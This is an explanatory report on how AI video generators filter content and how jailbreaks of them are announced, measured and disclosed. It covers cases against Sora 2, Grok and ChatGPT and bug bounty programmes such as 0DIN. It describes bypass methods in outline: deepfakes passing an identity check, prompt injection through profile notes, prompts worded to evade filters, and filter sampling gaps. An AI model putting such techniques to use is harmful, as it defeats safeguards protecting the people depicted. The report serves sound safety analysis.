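# Jailbreak disclosures for new video generation models and what they show about safeguards

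## How video generators filter content and what counts as a jailbreak

An AI video generator turns a written request, often with a picture or sound clip attached, into a short video. Most people use one through a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's computers and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software). Runway, Google and ByteDance run such services. OpenAI ran one called Sora until April 2026.

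Companies that offer video generators forbid certain content, such as sexual material involving children, and enforce their rules with safeguards, meaning any measure against prohibited output, from choices about training data to filters and identity checks. Soon after a new generator comes out, someone often announces that they have jailbroken it. Headlines use the word much more broadly, but strictly, a jailbreak is an input that makes a system produce content its safeguards exist to block. A jailbreak disclosure is a report, public or private, that people can bypass the safeguards of a named system.

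### From prompt to finished clip

An input filter checks a user's text and uploads before the model generates a video. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the developer's published account of the model's tests, limits and safeguards, lists several tools for this stage. Sora had blocklists of forbidden words, a classifier (a model that sorts material into allowed and forbidden), and a customised version of GPT that read the text and uploads together. A language model also rewrote the user's text before generation and removed the names of public figures.

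Uploads get a further check for child abuse material. According to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the company compares everything users provide with databases of hashes, digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hashes only match material already catalogued, so Runway also runs a classifier to detect new images. Its staff review whatever these tools flag, and in 2025 the company sent 516 reports to the CyberTipline of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

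An input filter checks only the request, so it can't detect harm that the model adds when it turns a harmless request into a video. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, gave a small open generator 130 plainly harmless requests set in risky surroundings. Their automatic labelling found harm in 23.8% of the resulting videos, compared with 2.7% for ordinary harmless requests. They attributed the 2.7% to labelling error. The generator had no safeguards of its own, though, and a large commercial model might add harmful content much less often.

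If the request passes, the model generates the clip, and the safeguard at this stage is how the model was trained. OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from Sora's training data. *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card for Google DeepMind's current video model, mentions a similar safety filter on training videos. Runway trains its models further after the initial training so that they avoid some kinds of harmful content. These measures change what a model tends to produce for all users, but they don't prevent harmful uses of permitted content. A model that has learned faces and embraces can show any two people embracing. The developers don't treat these measures as enough. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes rigorous filtering of the training data but acknowledges that, without its other protections, the model might still produce violence, sexual content or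 terrorist material.

The finished clip then goes through an output filter, which checks the generated frames and sound. For Sora 2, OpenAI scanned video frames, written descriptions of the scene and audio transcripts. It also used what it called a reasoning monitor, a model trained to reason through the content rules and apply them to the result. An output filter can catch harmful content that wasn't in the request, but how much it catches depends on how much of the clip it scans. In the first Sora, the output classifiers for child safety scanned two frames per second, and the scan for deceptive election content checked one. At 24 frames per second, a standard film rate, each scan would skip at least 22 of every 24 frames. Transcripts also leave out how the voice sounds.

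Customers can sometimes tell which stage blocked a request. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Veo video model, documents an error message for a rejected input. When the output filter removes something, the customer gets fewer videos than they asked for. These signs also help an outside tester work out which filter is active. A successful attempt shows only that every layer let the clip through.

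Some harm depends on facts that none of these checks can detect. In OpenAI's example, a film-maker can use a generated protest scene honestly, but someone else can post the same clip as footage of a real event. The generator never receives the caption that makes the clip misleading. A filter also cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to appear, so services either ask users to declare consent or run a separate identity check.

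Account enforcement and feed monitoring add two more layers of safeguards. Runway warns developers on its *Content Moderation System* page that too many blocked requests will lead to suspension, and it charges for blocked requests at the normal rate. Because account enforcement relies on a user's history, it can catch someone who keeps probing a filter, but it is much weaker against someone who succeeds on the first try. Sora also needed safeguards for its social feed. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes OpenAI's automated scans of everything in the feed, with human reviewers focusing on the most serious harms.

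The other is provenance marking, a watermark or embedded record showing that AI made the video. Runway and OpenAI adopted C2PA, an industry standard for a signed record of origin inside the file. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into every Omni video, according to its *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*. Marking helps when someone or a social media platform later wants to know where a clip came from, but it doesn't prevent the video from being made.

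### Why video is harder to filter than a still image

The simplest way to filter video is to run an image filter on a sample of frames, but this fails when the harm lies in the sequence. Cao, Ding and colleagues give the examples of a hand reaching toward a stove and a figure stepping over a railing, where each frame is unremarkable and the danger is in what happens next. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed people clips that a frame-by-frame checker had passed. The viewers would have blocked 70.6% of these clips, but only 16.0% when the frames were shuffled. A filter that ignores order gives both versions the same score, so no threshold can block one and pass the other.

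Sampling more frames helps catch harmful clips that get through only because the harmful frame falls between two samples. It doesn't help when every frame is harmless on its own and only the sequence is harmful. Detecting those clips requires checkers that read the frames as a sequence, which need more computing power and still make mistakes. In the tests by Cao, Ding and colleagues, every detector performed worst on the harmful sequential action category.

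In videos with sound, a harmless picture can carry a threatening voice-over, and an ordinary sentence can become harmful when paired with the wrong picture. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, tried to grade such videos automatically, using three commercial AI models as judges. The models agreed unanimously on only 62.29% of the outputs, and human review showed that they had missed harm arising from sound and picture together. For their main results, the researchers instead had three human experts label all 32,592 outputs, and the experts agreed unanimously on 96.26% of them. Trained people could therefore recognize the harm consistently, so the problem was with the automated judges, which are closely related to the models that services use as filters.

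Text and pictures that are harmless separately can also produce a harmful video when combined. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of two presidential candidates and a request that the two people hug, which together yield a realistic video of something that never happened. The benchmark holds 392 such pairs of text and opening frame. In seven of its ten categories, guards that read only the text or only the picture failed 80% of the time. The test used older generators, including Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and the first version of Kling, but the difficulty does not depend on the generator. A text filter cannot detect a problem in the picture, as *ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out, and a check on the finished video acts only once the harmful video exists.

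A filter that reads all the inputs at once, as OpenAI's did for text and images in 2024, can still fail to work out what they mean in combination. Jiang and colleagues tested two guard models that accept text, images, audio and video together on 11,024 harmful requests, each combining at least two of these. One model caught 61.35% and the other 71.50%. Both did worse on requests with three or four parts than on those with two. These were research models and general-purpose models, and a company's private filter may do better.

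### When the viewer sees the frames first

The description so far assumes that the service checks the finished clip before showing it. A streaming generator instead produces video in short pieces, and the user watches each piece as it arrives, often steering the scene along the way. In *Moderation in Real Time* (September 2026), written as Runway prepared to release models of this type, the company's Conner McDowell explains that the user will see the generation before Runway can run its final safety check.

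Runway moderates streamed video in three stages. First, a faster input filter screens the request. While the video streams, the system sends frames to Zentropi's moderation model, CoPE-B, and stops the stream if the model finds a problem. Before the user can download or share the video, the system checks the whole clip, because a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context. CoPE-B is built for speed and uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) at a time.

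A check takes less than half a second on average, so at 24 frames a second, up to a dozen frames appear on the user's screen before the stream stops. McDowell acknowledges that in Runway's tests the input filter stopped the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as nudity, before the cut. Runway doesn't say how often this happened, and some checks may take longer than half a second. The whole-clip check protects people who might receive the video later, but the user has already seen what was streamed.

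Cao, Ding and colleagues propose measuring this as exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the system acts. Across 599 streams of 81 frames each, average exposure was 46.25 frames with no defence. An image filter that checked two frames a second reduced it to 12.10, and one that checked all 16 frames of each second reduced it to 9.36. A video-reading model that checked every piece of the stream reduced it to 0.91.

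That last option takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also built a lightweight detector that checks the generator's internal state and runs the video-reading model only when something looks suspicious. This left 2.35 harmful frames, and the video-reading model had to score only about a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video. Their system holds back a suspicious piece until the check is done, which delays each stream by about 0.14 seconds, whereas Runway's plays the frames while the check runs. Holding back is safer, provided the detector flags the right pieces. It often failed to do so when requests changed partway through the stream, and exposure rose to 6.63 frames.

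### Five things that headlines call a jailbreak

With the layers laid out, the claims that follow a release are easier to tell apart.

**Bypassing a working filter** is the standard case, in which someone finds an input that gets past a safeguard that stops ordinary attempts. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at UC Berkeley, told the news site 404 Media in October 2025 that Sora 2 refused requests that named Hitler, but users were still getting videos of him. They got past a text filter tied to the name, and the output filter evidently did not catch the videos.

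Users need no skill to discover that a service has no filter, since it simply complies with their requests. Shortly after ByteDance released its Seedance 2.0 model in China in early 2026, a generated clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt led six Hollywood studios to demand that the company block such videos. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ByteDance added safeguards when it brought the model to its editing app CapCut, including a block on uploaded images of real faces. This order of events suggests that the Chinese release had no filter, though it may have had a weak one.

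**Defeating an identity check** means getting the service to accept the user as someone else, or as having someone else's permission. Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature first called cameo, which recorded their face and voice. Soon after the launch, outsiders reported that they could fool the check. The content filters may then work correctly and still let the video through, because the check has wrongly confirmed that the person agreed.

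**Removing a watermark** happens after generation and doesn't involve the generator. Every Sora 2 video carried a visible logo at launch. Within days, about half a dozen websites offered to remove it, 404 Media reported in *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. The reporters tried three, and each removed the logo seamlessly in seconds. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told them that other tools also break the hidden C2PA record. One unmarked AI video of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway had drawn almost 5 million likes on TikTok, and many commenters had believed it was real. Farid found the removal tools predictable because similar ones had appeared within hours of earlier releases. Neither expert wanted companies to drop watermarks. Tobac called them the bare minimum and argued that social media platforms must also check what people upload.

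**Running an open-weight model without filters** does not bypass any safeguards. An open-weight model, such as LTX-2, is one whose parameters anyone can download. When someone runs it on their own machine, there is no hosted input filter, output filter or account, so only the effects of training still limit what it generates.

Under the strict definition, bypassing a filter and defeating an identity check are both jailbreaks, because in each case an input gets prohibited content out of a system built to refuse it. Missing filters, removable watermarks and open-weight models are also real safety problems, but they have different remedies. A company can add a missing filter in a day if it wants to. It can make a watermark harder to remove, but it can't control the removal tools that other people build. No operator can patch an open-weight model that is already on thousands of computers.

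### One model, several sets of rules

Unless a model's weights are open, most of its filters are part of the service that runs it, so one site can block a request that another site fulfils with the same model. Seedance 2.0 is available through CapCut, ByteDance's developer services and outside companies such as Higgsfield. When CapCut added the model, it was unclear whether the new safeguards applied to videos made through those outside companies.

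These differences are often deliberate. Runway lets developers choose a less strict setting for recognisable public figures. Google Cloud rejects photorealistic videos of prominent people unless it has approved the customer's project for them, and it requires similar approval for depictions of children. Google's filters for Omni also vary by region. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom cannot upload images containing minors for editing.

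A headline that a model "has been jailbroken" is incomplete. A useful disclosure names the site or API, the region, the account type and the date. Without those details, a second tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the company has fixed the problem or the first tester used a service with looser filters.

### Attack success rate, block rate and over-blocking

One of the main measures researchers and companies use for safeguards is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, that yield prohibited content. The two can differ widely. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, so the same filter could be reported as failing 10% or 65% of the time. Jiang and colleagues counted requests, treating a request as a success if the video showed the intended harm and as a failure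 if it was refused. The rate was 91.65% for the open LTX-2 and 34.02% for the hosted Seedance 2.0. Seedance's filters explain part of the gap, but the two models also differ in training and ability.

The block rate is the share of prohibited requests or outputs that the safeguards stop. In its 2024 system card, OpenAI calculated it as the share of violating samples that its checks stopped, and called it "accuracy". OpenAI called it "not_unsafe" in the Sora 2 card, and the change of name makes its published rates harder to compare.

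The block rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a request can pass the filter without producing a harmful video. Cao, Ding and colleagues tested a text filter that blocked 366 of 374 unsafe requests, a block rate of 97.9%. The attack success rate was zero, because none of the eight requests that got through produced a video they labelled as harmful. The choice of test requests matters even more. Those 374 requests named the intended harm. The same filter blocked 21.8% of 509 requests that were written with a harmful aim or set in a risky domain but named no harm.

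Over-blocking is the opposite error, refusing requests that the rules allow. For Sora 2, OpenAI reported "not_overrefuse", the share of harmless content that the filters let through. A block rate means little without this figure, since a service that refused everything would have a perfect block rate. Over-blocking can also affect some users more than others. The text filter in the study by Cao, Ding and colleagues refused none of 225 ordinary harmless requests, but it refused 20.8% of the harmless requests set in risky surroundings, which a documentary-maker or a safety instructor might well send.

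## Public announcements made soon after a release

Most claims that someone has jailbroken a new video generator don't include a success rate. A person or company gets past a safeguard once or a few times and posts a clip or screenshot while the launch is still in the news, and reporters then cover the claim.

### Who makes the announcements, and how quickly

The practice developed around chatbots. Its best-known figure is a pseudonymous jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter, and posts on X. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 pm Pliny posted a prompt that bypassed the model's restrictions, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Pliny published the whole prompt, so anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. ChatGPT's responses to it were fairly mild, such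 as explicit song lyrics and an attempt to diagnose a patient from an uploaded X-ray. Pliny's other jailbreaks had produced instructions for making methamphetamine and pictures of pop stars taking drugs.

Later models have also been jailbroken soon after launch. In July 2025, the chatbot model Grok-4 was jailbroken within two days of its release, according to the news report on which OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is based. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Schneier (2026) noted that someone had taken only days to bypass restrictions meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks. Commenters on his post credited Pliny.

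None of these were video generators, and there appears to be no record of a launch-day announcement by Pliny about one. Pliny's results with chatbots may not apply to video generators. Pliny told VentureBeat that the hardest systems to break were those that limited user input and those with strict filtering steps that wiped the whole conversation. Hosted video services usually have an output filter that does a similar job, so someone who can get past a chatbot's training with prompts in an afternoon may need longer with a video service.

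A quick jailbreak is also weaker evidence of a poor filter than it seems. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, an article for TIME, that Sora 2's app reached a million downloads in under five days, even though users needed an invitation. With that many people trying a product, somebody will find a hole in a fairly good filter. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of finding a bypass on the first day, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. The time between launch and jailbreak depends on how many people are trying and how skilled they are, as well as on how weak the filter is.

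Jailbreak announcements differ in how much they disclose. Pliny posts the working prompts, which lets others check the claim but also use the jailbreak. Companies that test AI systems tend to publish their results and withhold the working details. Those who publish also differ in whether they warn the developer first and delay publication, as is common in software security. Pliny regards open publication as a public service and told VentureBeat that most AI companies agree. Pliny also said the companies had issued a fair number of warnings but never a ban.

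### Sora 2's identity check

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 together with a social app. In its launch announcement, *Sora 2*, the company told users they were "in control of your likeness end-to-end" and that only they decided who could use it. That promise depended on the identity check for the cameo feature. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus*, a user creating a cameo said three numbers on camera and looked in several directions. The movements were meant to show a live person was in front of the camera. The user also had to state aloud that they weren't impersonating anyone.

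Within 24 hours of the launch, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection software, got past Sora 2's identity check by impersonating other people. Its chief executive, Colman, writes in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* that his staff appeared on camera as several well-known chief executives and entertainers, using deepfakes built from public footage. Sora accepted all of the deepfakes.

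Colman shows a picture of the screen confirming a successful sign-up and a capture of a Sora video with a celebrity's likeness. He doesn't name the people his staff impersonated or mention telling OpenAI before publishing.

He also doesn't say how many attempts the team made, so "every attempt succeeded" is hard to interpret. If the team tried three people and succeeded all three times, a check that failed only 37% of the time would still produce that result in about one of every twenty such experiments. With ten successes out of ten, the same reasoning gives a failure rate of at least 74%. The claim could therefore describe a check that was close to useless against this attack, or one that usually stopped it but happened to fail each time the team tried.

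Still, the exact rate matters less for an identity check than for a content filter. A user who gets one request past a content filter gets one bad clip, but an impostor who passes an identity check once can keep making videos with somebody's face and voice until someone notices.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to try to get around the protections, and that the company was continually strengthening Sora against this kind of misuse. In the statement Ostrovsky quotes, OpenAI doesn't deny that the bypass worked. The two companies disagreed about how hard it had been. Colman told TIME that anybody could do it with off-the-shelf tools, and that "any smart 10th grader" could figure those tools out.

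Neither of them offered evidence on that point, and how worried people should be depends on it. Reality Defender's staff work with deepfakes professionally, so their success on the first day is little evidence of what a teenager could do. But an attack that takes a specialist to build can become easy to use once somebody packages it as an app. Settling the question would require testing how many people without such experience can pass the check.

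*Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a commentary written soon after the launch, said that OpenAI was "by all reports" doing a good job of keeping real people out of videos unless they had consented. This needn't contradict Colman, because an ordinary user who asks for a video of a celebrity is refused. Reality Defender attacked the procedure for giving consent, something few users would think of trying.

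### A profile setting that changed other people's videos

Theo Browne, a software developer, found a different weakness in the same feature. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, described it on his blog on 3 October, three days after the launch.

A person with a cameo could write a note in their profile about how they should look, and the note took effect whenever a friend put that cameo in a video. Browne noticed that the note could also change the rest of the video. He demonstrated this with one note that made all the characters speak Spanish and another that called for everyone except him to be under three feet tall.

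Willison thought this happened because Sora joined the note to the friend's request and gave the model both as one piece of text. If so, the model could not reliably tell which instructions came from the person making the video. Security researchers call this flaw prompt injection. It occurs when a system follows text from one source as a command in someone else's session, instead of treating it as information.

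By the strict definition this wasn't a jailbreak, since neither demonstration broke OpenAI's content rules. The failure was in the step that assembles the request, which is separate from the filters. A malicious note might also have carried prohibited content into a friend's video, depending on whether the input filter read the friend's request alone or the combined text. The two clips were harmless, so they don't show which text the filter read. OpenAI had promised control to the person whose face appeared in the video, but here that person had too much of it, at the expense of whoever was making the video.

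Browne's finding is better evidence than most launch-week claims. The notes were harmless, so he could show exactly what he had written. Anyone with a cameo and a willing friend could repeat the test in minutes, and Willison had explained what to look for.

Willison mentions no warning to OpenAI beforehand and no reply from it. About a week after the launch, Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, announced that users could write restrictions on how others used their cameo, such as a ban on political commentary. 9to5Mac reported that these restrictions went into the same preferences menu. But The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* describes the change as a response to criticism of abusive deepfakes, which is a different complaint from Browne's. *Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self* reports that another OpenAI employee, Thomas Dimson, suggested people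 use their preferences to put their double in a particular baseball cap in every video. So OpenAI wanted these preferences to shape other people's videos. Fixing what Browne found would mean limiting each preference to the person who wrote it, which is harder than removing the preferences altogether.

### A Grok bypass that Axios could not reproduce

On 14 July 2026, Mindgard, a British startup that tests the security of AI systems, published a way to bypass the image safeguards of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Mindgard and the reporters who followed up tested only still images, not video. The case is still relevant because a news organisation tried to repeat the result, which seldom happens with launch-week claims about video.

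The finding came out of earlier work on ChatGPT. In early May, Mindgard examined a widely shared prompt that produced strange pictures and found that changing a word or two led ChatGPT to generate scenes of sexual abuse and torture. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the company found on 11 June that the technique also worked on Grok and wrote to the developer's safety address the next day. It received an automated response and published 32 days later.

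The prompt did not explicitly request sexual or violent content, so an input filter had little to detect. If Grok had an output filter, it did not block these images. Mindgard published some of the images with its post. It also showed Axios the prompt and a video of the bypass working over the weekend before the story ran.

When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused to make an image. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited content, according to Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

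Several things could explain the mismatch. SpaceXAI may have changed something in the days between the demonstration and Axios's test, or it may apply different filters to different accounts. The bypass may also work only some of the time, as Mindgard suggested. Axios doesn't say how many times it tried, and a few refusals would rule out very little. If the bypass worked 45% of the time, five attempts would all be refused about once in twenty tests. Even thirty straight refusals would be compatible with a success rate of just under 10%, which is high enough for someone willing to keep trying. Axios's result makes it unlikely that the bypass worked nearly every time on the account Axios used, but it doesn't contradict the rest of Mindgard's claim.

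It's also unclear how much of this content SpaceXAI meant to block. The company warns in its terms of service that Grok may respond to suggestive language with sexual situations or violence. The refusals Axios met show that some safeguard applied to this request, but they don't show which pictures of nude adults or bloody horror scenes the company means to block. The developer's intention was much clearer in the other cases in this section.

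Mindgard also compares the two systems. It found ChatGPT's pictures realistic and degrading, like leaked crime-scene photographs, while Grok's looked like horror films or magazine shoots. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the difference could come from what each company used in training. That may be right, but Mindgard doesn't say how many images it made with each system or how it chose the ones it describes, and a few striking pictures from each can't establish what either model usually produces.

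### What one success proves

A working demonstration is most effective against a promise that allows no exceptions. OpenAI had told Sora users that only they decided who could use their likeness, and one successful impersonation is enough to refute that. One success would not refute a claim that filters stop 98% of prohibited requests, because that claim allows for 2% getting through.

A public jailbreak demonstration doesn't show how often a safeguard fails, because the announcer usually stops once an attempt works. The same clip could come from someone who succeeded on the first attempt or someone who needed 300. Readers could learn a lot about the filter from the 299 failed attempts, but people don't post them because they are dull to watch.

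Across a whole platform, too, the clips that spread after a launch are the funniest, the most impressive or the most blatant in breaking the rules. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* warns that they are "not a representative sample", and says the same of the showcase videos, which OpenAI picked to look good. It also includes one user's reply to a question about how Sora 2's copyright filters were doing. The user said that the service blocked blatant requests before generation, while disguised ones ran and were then caught by a later check, which describes two layers working as designed. Another request, for a time-lapse of a Dyson sphere (an imaginary structure built around a star) set to uplifting music, was refused. Reports like these are directly relevant to block rates and over-blocking, but they attract far less attention than a successful jailbreak.

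A claim may also stop being true soon after someone makes it, and people disagree about when that has happened. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o jailbreak, but in the same article Pliny said that none of these jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, because a few retries or small changes in wording always got them working again. VentureBeat was judging whether the published text still works when a stranger pastes it in, which matters for casual misuse. Pliny was judging whether a skilled person can still get through by roughly the same route, which matters for misuse by anyone determined. Axios and Mindgard were probably judging different things in a similar way.

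The skill a jailbreak requires also complicates the inference. One of Schneier's readers, Matthias Urlichs, argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak didn't mean much, because Pliny seemed to have needed many tricks and experience that the vast majority of users lack. That argument is reasonable if the inventor keeps the method private, but it is much weaker once the inventor posts it, as Pliny did in 2024, because everybody else then only has to copy it. Publication also shows the developer exactly what to block, so how much harm follows depends partly on whether the developer blocks the method before others copy it.

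### What the announcers gain

The people who make these announcements mostly have something to sell or an audience to please. In an account of defeating Sora's check, Colman says two lines of code can protect any verification system better than the platforms do, and ends by inviting readers to try Reality Defender's product. Mindgard opens its page by asking whether the reader has an AI product going live, and lists among its lessons that organisations need independent red teaming, which Mindgard provides. Individuals gain followers and sometimes work. Pliny told VentureBeat about contract jobs that included some red teaming, and described guardrails and content filters as "relatively fruitless endeavors". Someone who thinks filters are pointless and wants companies to remove them is unlikely to spend much time documenting the cases where they work.

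Reality Defender's commercial interest does not invalidate a working demonstration. If a deepfake got through Sora's identity check, the check had a flaw. Most people with the skills to find such flaws make their living from this work, so ignoring everyone with a commercial interest would leave few testers.

That reply assumes the demonstration is genuine, which a clip alone can't prove. Someone could make a prohibited video with an open-weight model and say it came from Sora. Only a second tester or the developer, who holds the records, can confirm the claim. Others could easily repeat Browne's finding. Reality Defender's claim has weaker support, since OpenAI had strong reason to dispute the bypass but didn't do so in its quoted statement. Mindgard showed a reporter both the prompt and a recording, which is more than most people who announce jailbreaks do, but the reporter's own attempts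 failed.

Motive matters more for the claims made about a demonstration than for the demonstration itself. Colman reports that Reality Defender's detector flagged all of the deepfakes with over 95% confidence, and presents this as proof that specialists can do what OpenAI couldn't. But his staff made the fakes, and he doesn't say how often the detector flags genuine people. A detector that called every video fake would have scored just as well. Colman also concludes that companies building generative AI "cannot police their own outputs", but his staff tested whether Sora could detect a fake in its input.

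Another argument for going public is that private reports don't always get results. Mindgard told OpenAI about the ChatGPT image problem in May 2026 and at first got only an automated reply, according to *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images*, Nairametrics' summary of the BBC's reporting. OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted the company in June, OpenAI said it had taken action, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, Capital FM's reprint of the BBC story. Publicity seems to have brought a faster response but not a lasting fix, since Mindgard reported in its July post that a minor variation of the prompt still worked.

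## Bug bounties, vulnerability databases and the rules of disclosure

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also report it privately, and is sometimes paid through a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. In software security, the finder usually tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay, which is called coordinated disclosure. Jailbreaks fit this system badly, and OpenAI and Google exclude most of them from their public bounties. Much of the public record on Sora jailbreaks comes instead from 0DIN, an outside programme.

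### How a report moves through 0DIN

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024 to pay for reports of flaws in other organisations' AI models. Under its rules, updated on 2 October 2026, a finder can begin with a short summary naming the model and the kind of flaw. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw qualifies and roughly how much it might pay. The finder then sends the full details and keeps them confidential while 0DIN tries to confirm them, normally within two weeks.

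If 0DIN confirms the report, it signs a contract with the submitter and pays within 30 days. It contacts the developer only after signing. The developer gets an overview and can ask for the full report.

0DIN's timing for publishing a flaw depends on where the flaw is. If it is in an application built around a model, and 0DIN has reached the developer, the developer gets up to 120 days before publication. 0DIN sets no deadline for flaws in the model itself, which include jailbreaks. It publishes those once it decides, at its "sole discretion", that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. A jailbreak that nobody fixes could therefore stay private for years, and the public records over-represent problems that 0DIN considers solved. Its *Public Disclosures* page has shown 92 public reports and 795 hidden ones.

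### One Sora record

An anonymous finder reported a Sora jailbreak on 13 March 2025. 0DIN published its record, *OpenAI Sora Guardrail Jailbreak*, 201 days later, on 30 September, the day OpenAI launched Sora 2. The record gives no version number, but the report date means it must concern the original Sora. Readers who see only the publication date could mistake it for a launch-day jailbreak of Sora 2. The record doesn't explain the timing or mention any test on the new model.

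0DIN rated the jailbreak low severity and gave it the lowest of five levels for social impact. On 0DIN's scale for nude imagery, the jailbreak also got the lowest level, which covers abstract or cartoonish figures. The public page has a summary, the dates and some classifications, while paying customers get the full prompts, variants and signatures for detecting the attack. The public page leaves out how many attempts the finder made, how OpenAI responded and what it changed, if anything.

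A second Sora record has the same two dates and low severity, and credits Edward Morris. 0DIN files this one under "guardrail jailbreak" and the anonymous one under "prompt injection", although both describe getting past Sora's restrictions on sexual or nude imagery. Anyone counting only the records filed under "guardrail jailbreak" would miss the anonymous one.

### What the scoreboard measures

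On its *Sora* scoreboard page, 0DIN lists 12 entries and calls the model "low risk". The ratings range from 1.4 to 6.0 out of 10 and average 3.6. Eight entries name Sora, and the other four are general or cover several models. Five of the 12 have timestamps within about five minutes of one another on 18 December 2025, so those times probably show when 0DIN processed a batch rather than when anyone found the flaws. Several of these five involve spoken dialogue, which the first Sora couldn't generate, so the page probably mixes results from two models.

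0DIN ties its rewards to potential harm rather than technical novelty, so a jailbreak that yields a mildly indecent cartoon gets a low rating whether it took great skill or anybody could have found it. A "low risk" rating therefore describes the model's output and is little evidence of how hard the filter was to bypass.

Software security has a common severity scale called CVSS, and 0DIN is trying to build a counterpart for jailbreaks, the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. One difficulty, according to *Beyond CVSS* by Intigriti, a company that runs bounty programmes, is that the prohibited output is itself the goal in a safety test, whereas an exploit in ordinary software is a route to further damage. Someone has to judge how bad that output is, and the answer depends on who might use it and against whom.

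0DIN's scales suit text better than video. The examples in its *Social Impact Score (SIS)* rise from bad language through drug recipes to weapons of mass destruction, and none involves a fake video of a real person. A sexual deepfake can do terrible damage to one person without endangering the public, so the closest match seems to be level 2 of 5, whose possible consequences include "individual harm". The five standard tests in the *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* all score written answers (instructions for two drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax, and a passage from *Harry Potter*), so someone who finds a video jailbreak has no equivalent test to run.

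### Why the number of reports is a poor guide

We can't infer from twelve entries how weak Sora's safeguards were, because the count also depends on how many people looked and what they expected to earn. Suppose 100 people search one generator and file 12 valid reports, while two people search another and file three. The second generator has fewer reports but over ten times as many per searcher, so it may well have the weaker safeguards.

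A few people do much of the searching at 0DIN. The top five contributors on the leaderboard in *AI Bug Bounty* have 392 submissions, 156 of them from one person. Morris, the finder credited in the second Sora record, is fourth with 49. If one or two of these people lost interest in a model, the number of reports about it could fall without any change to its filters.

Bounties also influence which flaws people look for. 0DIN's *Program Scope* page lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters. The models it named in June 2026 included OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 but no dedicated video generator. Sora had closed by then, and anyone reporting a jailbreak for another video service would have had to use the category "Other Models". If 0DIN has few records for a new video generator, the most likely reason is that few people have looked for flaws in it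 on 0DIN's behalf.

Rules about duplicate reports also affect the count. For a low-severity flaw, 0DIN pays the first person to report it the full bounty, the second 50% and the third 20%, and gives everyone after that only credit. This discourages people from confirming a known jailbreak, although repeated confirmations would help show how reliably it works.

Automation is also changing how much people search for flaws. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that widely available AI tools had caused a surge in vulnerability reports across the software industry. The Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for widely used software, paused new submissions because of the influx. A rising count of reports may mean only that searching has become easier, and a pause in submissions would cut the count to zero without fixing any flaws.

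Combining databases can make the problem worse. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue run by an American nonprofit, includes some of 0DIN's reports. Its *Database* page lists both Sora jailbreaks described above as reported on 19 February 2026, eleven months after the finders reported them to 0DIN. Someone who merged the two lists without matching the titles would count each jailbreak twice and date one copy to the wrong year.

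AVID usefully grades evidence. An "Issue" rests on one sample or a handful, while a "Measurement" has data and a metric behind it. Both Sora records and the seven DALL-E 3 jailbreaks listed near them are Issues, but most of the text jailbreaks in the same group are Measurements. At least in this catalogue, the evidence on pictures and video is thinner than the evidence on text.

AVID also has a separate class, "vulnerability", for failures that recur. When the database relaunched in 2026, it added 277 reports but no new vulnerabilities. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the field hasn't yet settled on a definition of an AI vulnerability.

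### Blocking a prompt and patching a flaw

An ordinary software flaw is usually in particular lines of code. After the developer corrects those lines, the exploit fails when the finder runs it again, and a new exploit needs a new flaw.

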